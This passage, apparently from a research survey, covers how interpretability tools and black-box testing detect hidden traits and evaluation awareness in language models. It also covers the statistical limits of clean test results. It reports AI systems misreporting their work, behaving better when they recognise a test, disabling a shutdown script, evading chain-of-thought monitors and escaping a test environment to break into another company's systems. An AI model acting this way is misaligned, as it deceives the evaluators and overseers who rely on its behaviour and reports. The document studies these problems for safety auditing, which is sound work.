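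A student can also change internally in ways that its answers do not show. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers began to represent unrelated images as closer to an animal or colour that their teacher loved or hated. The shift was about as large in both cases. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite 9% of the time, while students of owl-hating teachers never did, so the sampled answers of the latter gave no sign that anything had transferred. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait would miss.

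Training successive generations of models on one another's output does not seem to make traits stronger. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested seven traits this way and found that they mostly weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

Model organisms can make a detection method look better than it is. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues reported that white-box methods were very effective at finding the secret word. They later realised that they had trained the model almost entirely on conversations about the word, which biased its activations towards the word all the time. When they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, the advantage disappeared. The sleeper-agent probe may have benefited from a similar side effect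 of training.

A planted property can also be unusually hard to find. Training taught the secret-word model to avoid one exact token, and a model that hides something for other reasons may have no such block. But Cywiński and colleagues expect that longer and more varied training might spread a secret more widely through the network, which would make white-box methods less effective.

The methods ranked differently on the censored models, which provide a partial check on the results from planted secrets. User-persona sampling was among the best methods for two of the planted secrets, but on the censored Qwen3 models it made answers less honest than asking directly. Prefilling the model's own reply remained useful. A method's success rate on one model organism therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will perform elsewhere. The censored models are not fully natural examples either, because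 their developers intended them to withhold these facts, so researchers can't use either kind of model to test whether the methods detect a goal that nobody meant to create.

Researchers do find unplanned behavior in ordinary models, but then they have no known correct explanation to check their interpretations against. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which the model had to write a program without using macros, a type of shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, a motive that appeared nowhere in the model's text. Anyone could check the program and see that the statement was false, but there was no independent record of the motive to test the NLA's descriptions against.

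## Do models recognise tests without saying so?

Safety testers often put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. The result applies to real use only if the model would act the same way there. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the testers will overrate its safety, and they won't be able to tell from its text if it never mentions the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested, is therefore the clearest case of an unspoken judgement that could change a model's behaviour and mislead its evaluators.

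Some models say so when they recognise a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Another Anthropic safety test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never wrote, even in its reasoning, that this might be a test. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to its activations, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

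### Ways of measuring it

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to have another model grade whether its text mentions one, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Testers could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model can then reread the whole transcript and combine clues that it had not put together while it was acting, and that it may not answer honestly.

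Three methods use the model's activations instead. One computes a direction from contrasting prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts in which the same task came from "a real user" in one prompt and "an AI evaluator" in the other. They took the average difference in activations at the last token as the direction and scored new prompts along it, as in the sleeper-agent follow-up.

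Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, used an NLA to describe the activation at each token, and had a grader look for references to a test. The grader would flag "This is a safety evaluation context" but not a description of someone analysing code. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. A single flagged description is enough for a transcript to count as showing test awareness, so if one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count on that basis alone.

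The J-lens method, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, relies on two words:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The probabilities come from the J-lens, and the score is an average over the layers where the J-space is active. Subtracting the values for unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", removes shifts that affect all words equally. The score is crude because a conversation about novels could also make "fictional" more probable.

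### Claude Opus 4.6 in tests and in real use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared real use of Claude with 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of ability. Their NLA method flagged two of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The flag rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. Two flags in 50 sessions are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so 5% is a rough dividing line, and tests just above it may not differ from real use.

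The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The method samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, and even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement did not mention a test. A low NLA rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

The researchers then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use. One exam question, for example, gave chemical measurements and asked which of four compounds produced them. In the rewritten version, a user says "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and asks for help. If the NLA tracks recognition, its rates should fall, and they should rise or fall when researchers steer the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test. Gurnee and colleagues repeated these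 checks with the J-lens on the same sets of tests:

| Comparison | NLA descriptions | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% for coding sessions | Higher than coding sessions on 12 of 16 tests, and higher than chats on 10 |
| Realistic rewrites against originals | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within noise | Lower on all 11 tests, significantly so on 8 |
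| Steering towards or away from "test" | Rose or fell as expected on all 6 tests | Rose or fell as expected on all 6 tests |

The two methods also tended to agree on individual turns. The NLA method, applied at the start of about 94,000 Claude turns in audit transcripts, flagged 198 of them. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of the unflagged turns with an AUC of 0.853.

None of this provides a ground truth, because testers know whether a situation is a test but cannot observe whether the model takes it for one. They can only check that the readings change in the expected direction when they alter something that should affect the model's judgement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat their rates as useful for comparing tests, and caution that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

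A second worry is that the tools respond to the style of a prompt. The realistic rewrites cannot settle this because they change the style too, so a tool that only detected exam-like prose would also give a lower reading for the chatty chemistry question. Real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful are a better control because they resemble alignment tests in content, and the NLA rate was low there as well. Steering addresses the worry more directly because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers added a "test" direction to the activations and then read those activations, so they may have partly recovered what they had put in.

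### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

Gurnee and colleagues studied whether recognising a test changes what a model does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the blackmail scenario, in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down that day. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair.

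The researchers collected 28 words and word fragments of this second kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", from the words that the J-lens ranked highly on these prompts. They removed the corresponding directions at every position, throughout the layers where the J-space is active, and ran each prompt 30 times with and without the change:

| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
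| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If removing the directions made no difference, all 13 attempts would fall in that group only about once in 10,000 experiments. The unchanged model typically began its reasoning by calling the situation a test of its ethics, while the altered model treated the shutdown as real. The altered model still declined in 93% of runs, usually reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances, so recognising the test was only one reason the model behaved well.

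However, the unchanged model usually wrote that it suspected a test. Removing the directions therefore removed both the internal representation and the written statement, which may itself have steered the rest of the reasoning towards declining. The experiment is good evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it does so when the model writes nothing about the test.

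Removing the 28 directions may also have disrupted something else in the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, so they did not show that removing 28 unrelated directions would leave its behaviour unchanged. They did run such a control in their experiment on avoiding the word "France", where an equally large change to another country's direction had much less effect.

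"Fake" is not specific to tests, either. It appeared in the J-lens lists when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results planted to manipulate it, and when Opus 4.6 inserted an invented bug into a program. Removing it might make a model less able to recognise deception in general, or dishonesty in its own conduct. The altered model reasoned coherently and often raised ethical objections, which is evidence against broad damage. To rule out the narrower effects, researchers would have to check whether it could still recognise a real fraud.

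### Whether the measures agree in open models

Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models, ranging from 7 to 49 billion parameters, represent and what they write. At the best layer in every model, their direction separated ordinary user messages from prompts in MASK, an honesty test, with an AUC above 0.7, and random directions did worse.

The comparison with random directions doesn't answer the objection about style, because the user messages and the MASK prompts differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that they built the direction from pairs matched on all three. But a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to style in unmatched text, and Noël showed that such directions depend heavily on the wording of the pairs. The result for Nemotron, one of the six models, adds to the doubt. At the last token, its direction worked only in the first few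 layers, where it seems more likely to reflect a surface cue than a judgement about the situation.

The models rarely wrote that they were in a test. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and used a judge model to look for signs of test awareness. The share of answers with any sign ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron to 6.1% for the larger Olmo model, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous.

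The direction's scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead to such statements. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. But the statements were so rare that a high correlation was impossible, so this is weak evidence of a split between what the models represent and what they state. Even a probe that ranked every answer scoring above zero for such statements ahead of the rest would reach only about 0.41 if 6.1% of answers did so, and about 0.07 if 0.17% did. All the prompts in this comparison were also tests, so the researchers could not check whether a model that registers the difference between tests and real use mentions it more in tests.

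Steering showed a clearer link in some models. On the judge's scale from 0 to 3, pushing activations towards the "AI evaluator" side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 for the larger one. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and strong steering sometimes stopped it from answering. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the scores, which were already close to zero.

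These experiments measured only what the models wrote about being in a test, not whether they behaved more honestly or safely, so they do not show how well either the internal representation or the written statements predict behaviour. They do suggest that the representation begins to form before any training as an assistant, because the direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in the Olmo models at that stage. It separated them better after training on example conversations, then changed little.

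### What the latest system cards report

Recent system cards, the reports on a model's tests and risks that developers publish with each major release, describe evaluation awareness as a growing problem. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine audit transcripts with interpretability tools and a judge score each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

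These figures come from a judge's interpretation of readings. They suggest that awareness changed behavior in more than two-fifths of the transcripts, but no experiment removed the awareness and compared the results. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the changes were or whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside test of a related model, measured how much cheating changed when the model was told it was being tested. It used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may also have worked as an instruction, by telling the model that its conduct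 counted as well as its score. Because the line announces the test, the result does not show what Fable 5.2 recognises unprompted. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

OpenAI tracks a broader category it calls metagaming, which covers any reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight outside the situation that the prompt describes. It has warned that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought. The news site Forkast reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at high effort. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

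GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz concludes that people should assume future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. This goes further than the finding, but it may be a sensible assumption for someone designing a test. The percentages for Claude and Astra come from different methods and scenarios, so they cannot show which company's models recognise tests more often.

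### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a safe model, which never blackmails anyone, from an unsafe one, which does so in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests. If the unsafe model never recognises a test, it has a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of completing 20 runs without blackmail, so 20 clean runs favour the safe model by about 87 to 1. If it recognises the test 90% of the time, its rate of blackmail falls to 2% per run and its chance of 20 clean runs rises to 67%, so the same result favours the safe model by only 1.5 to 1. If it recognises every test, the tester cannot distinguish the two models with any number of clean runs.

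Recognising a test does no harm if the model acts the same way regardless. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to do this, and the runs in which the altered Sonnet 4.5 still declined to blackmail suggest that it often does. A tester therefore needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Realistic scenarios make recognition less frequent, and repeating a test after removing the model's representation of being tested, with proper controls, helps to estimate the change in behaviour.

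Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test. A model that recognises a test without saying so is harder to deal with, because the evaluator has no such reason to stop. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the research organisation METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR added that traditional tests before release cannot establish whether they have, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

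## What can a model's text establish on its own?

A transcript in which a model writes working malware proves that the model can and sometimes does write it, but a thousand transcripts without malware don't prove that it can't or won't, because the next prompt may be unlike the earlier ones. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make this point about black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. These methods can show that a failure exists by finding an input that produces it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there is no such input.

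A model that answers one yes-or-no question correctly may have guessed, so testers need tasks that are hard to pass by luck. A model's output also doesn't show why the model produced it.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses. If trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 clean trials can therefore reject failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the general formula for the number of clean trials needed to rule out a rate of ε:

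n = log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1%, *n* is 2,995. For small rates, the ceiling is close to 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a method for estimating how many documents match a description. When a sample contains no matches, it uses the 90% version, 2.3/*n*.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures in real use is the failure rate times the number of uses. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure per million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

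The number of clean trials needed to approve a model depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should approve the model only if the clean result is at least 100 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. That takes 915 clean trials if the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These figures assume that the safe model causes harm half as often as the unsafe one. If it never caused harm, about half as many trials would be enough. The paper considers 915 trials well within current practice and 92,097 out of reach.

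All these calculations assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a simple assumption for engineers to make, and raises the possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass. The assumption can easily be false for language models. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and whether the model fails depends only on the prompt. The 3,000 runs then amount to 100 trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 3%. The ceiling also rises if graders miss failures. If they miss half, 3,000 independent trials with no recorded failures put it at 0.2%.

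Published results are often hard to convert into a bound of this kind. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A 0% reported without a count may also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

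The trials must also resemble real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that a failure might appear only after release because users may make different kinds of requests than testers do, and because they make far more of them. Running more trials addresses only the second problem. Three thousand trials in English without a failure don't show how often the model fails in Thai, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in all 3,000 than it does in real use.

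### Two functions that pass the same tests

The functions *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) both return 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, because one of the brackets in *g* is zero each time. A tester who also tries 4 can tell them apart, since *f* returns 4 and *g* returns 10. But multiplying the brackets in *g* by (*x* − 4) gives a new function that also returns 4 for the input 4. However many inputs the tester tries, some other function agrees with *f* on all of them and differs elsewhere, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

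A language model that behaved like *g* might write secure code unless the prompt contained one particular ten-token phrase. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ such phrases, so nobody could try them all. Testers instead assume that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. That assumption is usually reasonable, because training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, but the sleeper agents were built to violate it.

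*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that a tester's estimate of a model's harm can be badly wrong, however they analyse the outputs, if triggers for harmful behaviour are so rare among test prompts that the tester can expect to hit at most about one. This limit remains even if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. If the trigger relies on cryptography, a tester with realistic computing power and no key can't distinguish the unsafe model from the safe one. The paper also proves that, under further assumptions, probing a model's internal states can overcome these limits.

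### Differences that no output can reveal

Two networks can also differ internally and give the same output for every input. Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons, where ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = 2h₁ + 3h₂

If *x* is 4, the activations are (4, 0) and the output is 8. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the activations to (40, 0), but the output is still 0.2 × 40 = 8. Swapping the original network's two neurons, along with their weights, gives activations of (0, 4) and the same output. The three networks give the same output for every *x*, so no one could distinguish them by their outputs alone.

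Adding a third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero would not change the output either, although a probe could read it. Similarly, Turner and colleagues report that many of the feature connections that researchers can calculate from Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they connect were never active together. Someone who read only the weights might wrongly conclude that the model uses those connections.

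Internal differences like these can't affect what a model writes while its weights stay fixed, but they can matter if someone trains it further. Under ordinary gradient descent, the change to an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation, so the first neuron's outgoing weight would change ten times as much in the rescaled network. Two networks with identical behaviour could therefore behave differently after the same training.

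### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who can only read text and one who can inspect the weights are able to answer different questions:

| Access | Question it newly answers |
|---|---|
| One printed answer | Can the model do this at all? |
| Repeated samples | How often does it do this? |
| Logits | How likely was an answer that it did not print? |
| Activations | What can a probe or lens decode from its state on this input? |
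| Weights | How does the output change if someone alters that state or trains the model further? |
| Training data | Where might the behaviour have come from? |

Logits help most with rare outputs. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a harmful reply probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is one in a million. An auditor would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, but could calculate its probability in a single run. However, the auditor has to specify the reply first, and a harmful answer may have countless phrasings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures such small probabilities on test queries and uses them to forecast the largest ones among the many more queries a model receives after release.

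Access to a model's weights also lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. Gradients show how small changes to the input would affect the output, so the auditor can use them to move towards a failure instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back harmful abilities that earlier training had suppressed.

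According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors' access to a model depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at black-box queries. Developers have security reasons for caution. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model. Both that paper and Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

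Outside investigators can have limited access even after a serious incident. In a recent case, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

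### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued that a model's text isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who rely on queries find only what those queries bring out, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues hoped that understanding a model's computation would provide evidence that a kind of failure is absent, which queries can't provide.

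One of their examples shows how hard that is. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. They wrote that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of polite answers. But the user's statement is in the prompt, so a powerful enough classifier would find it in any model's activations, and a weaker classifier's failure would prove little. Activations, like outputs, would also be available only for the prompts that somebody ran, so covering every input would require understanding the weights.

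Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors need at least black-box access to a model, though they agreed that this is sometimes not enough. Knowing how a developer trained a model does not show how it will behave, since the same procedure can produce models that behave differently. Queries test the model itself, and the same audit still works after the developer changes the architecture.

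Cen and Alur also treated an audit as a statistical test, which can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it. If the law presumes that a model complies, a clean audit only fails to overturn that presumption, and the developer gains nothing by providing more evidence. If the law presumes that the model fails at least 0.1% of the time, 3,000 suitable clean trials can overturn that presumption, and the developer has to supply them. No number of clean trials can show that the failure rate is zero.

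Goyal, Cen and colleagues then measured the benefit of deeper access on three tasks. One task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that the number of queries mattered more, because the quantity being estimated is a difference between average outputs.

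The second task tested whether an auditor could catch a developer cheating by sometimes answering a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries were available. Adding the logit and the hidden layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. An auditor with only black-box evidence therefore has to trust that the answers come from the model under audit.

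For the third task, the researchers trained lie detectors on four language models, using replies to true-or-false questions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the AUC by 0.13 on average, and further layers added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the detectors reached an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts.

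That comparison favours internal access, because the text-only detectors worked from compressed word counts and could not check facts. A reader who knew the right answers could have caught most of these lies from the text. The detectors also transferred poorly, and even with full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, models changed their answers because a user had stated harmful intentions. There, detectors with access to hidden layers did slightly worse than those using only output probabilities.

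### Why behaviour remains the reference point

A chatbot can harm someone only through what it writes or does. If a model had a malicious goal that changed no output on any input, the goal would be harmless, at least until further training. The reason to look inside a model is that nobody can test every input. A reader can judge text without a theory of what a direction in activation space means, for example by seeing that a program deletes the wrong files. But these judgments can be contentious. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found that a Gemma model failed to refuse in about 14% of its responses, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6%, so the comparison depends partly on what counts as a failure.

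Sometimes text and a few well-chosen prompts are enough to explain a behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems but would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not need to examine the model's internals, which would have been expensive for a model of that size.

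Researchers also need a model's behaviour to check whether internal tools work. They labelled the replies used to train the lie detectors by comparing what a model answered with what it normally answered, and they needed a similar comparison on new kinds of lie to discover that the detectors did not generalise. An auditor with activations but no such labels could not have discovered this.

### Where the internal tools stand

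Nanda's team learned the same lesson from sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without finding out whether this made them more useful. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues now recommend judging methods by tasks with checkable results, such as finding a goal planted in a model, and trying prompts and simple probes first.

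Nanda and colleagues also dropped a complete account of a network's workings as their main goal. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach", and according to the post's summary, most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments. They concede that more ambitious work might succeed with time. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

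Even an incomplete understanding of a model's internals can help correct a misleading test. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at recognising such tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They still relied on the model's outputs to measure that rate, and some of the 8% may have been a side effect of the steering.

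Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team is putting more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that text may be becoming a worse guide to what models compute. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs internal tools to investigate incidents, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

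Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

For now, developers have to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training process itself and an alignment assessment. It rates each line of evidence as weaker than the overall conclusion. Combining them helps only if they would not all fail for the same reason, and the report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That could undermine both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models.
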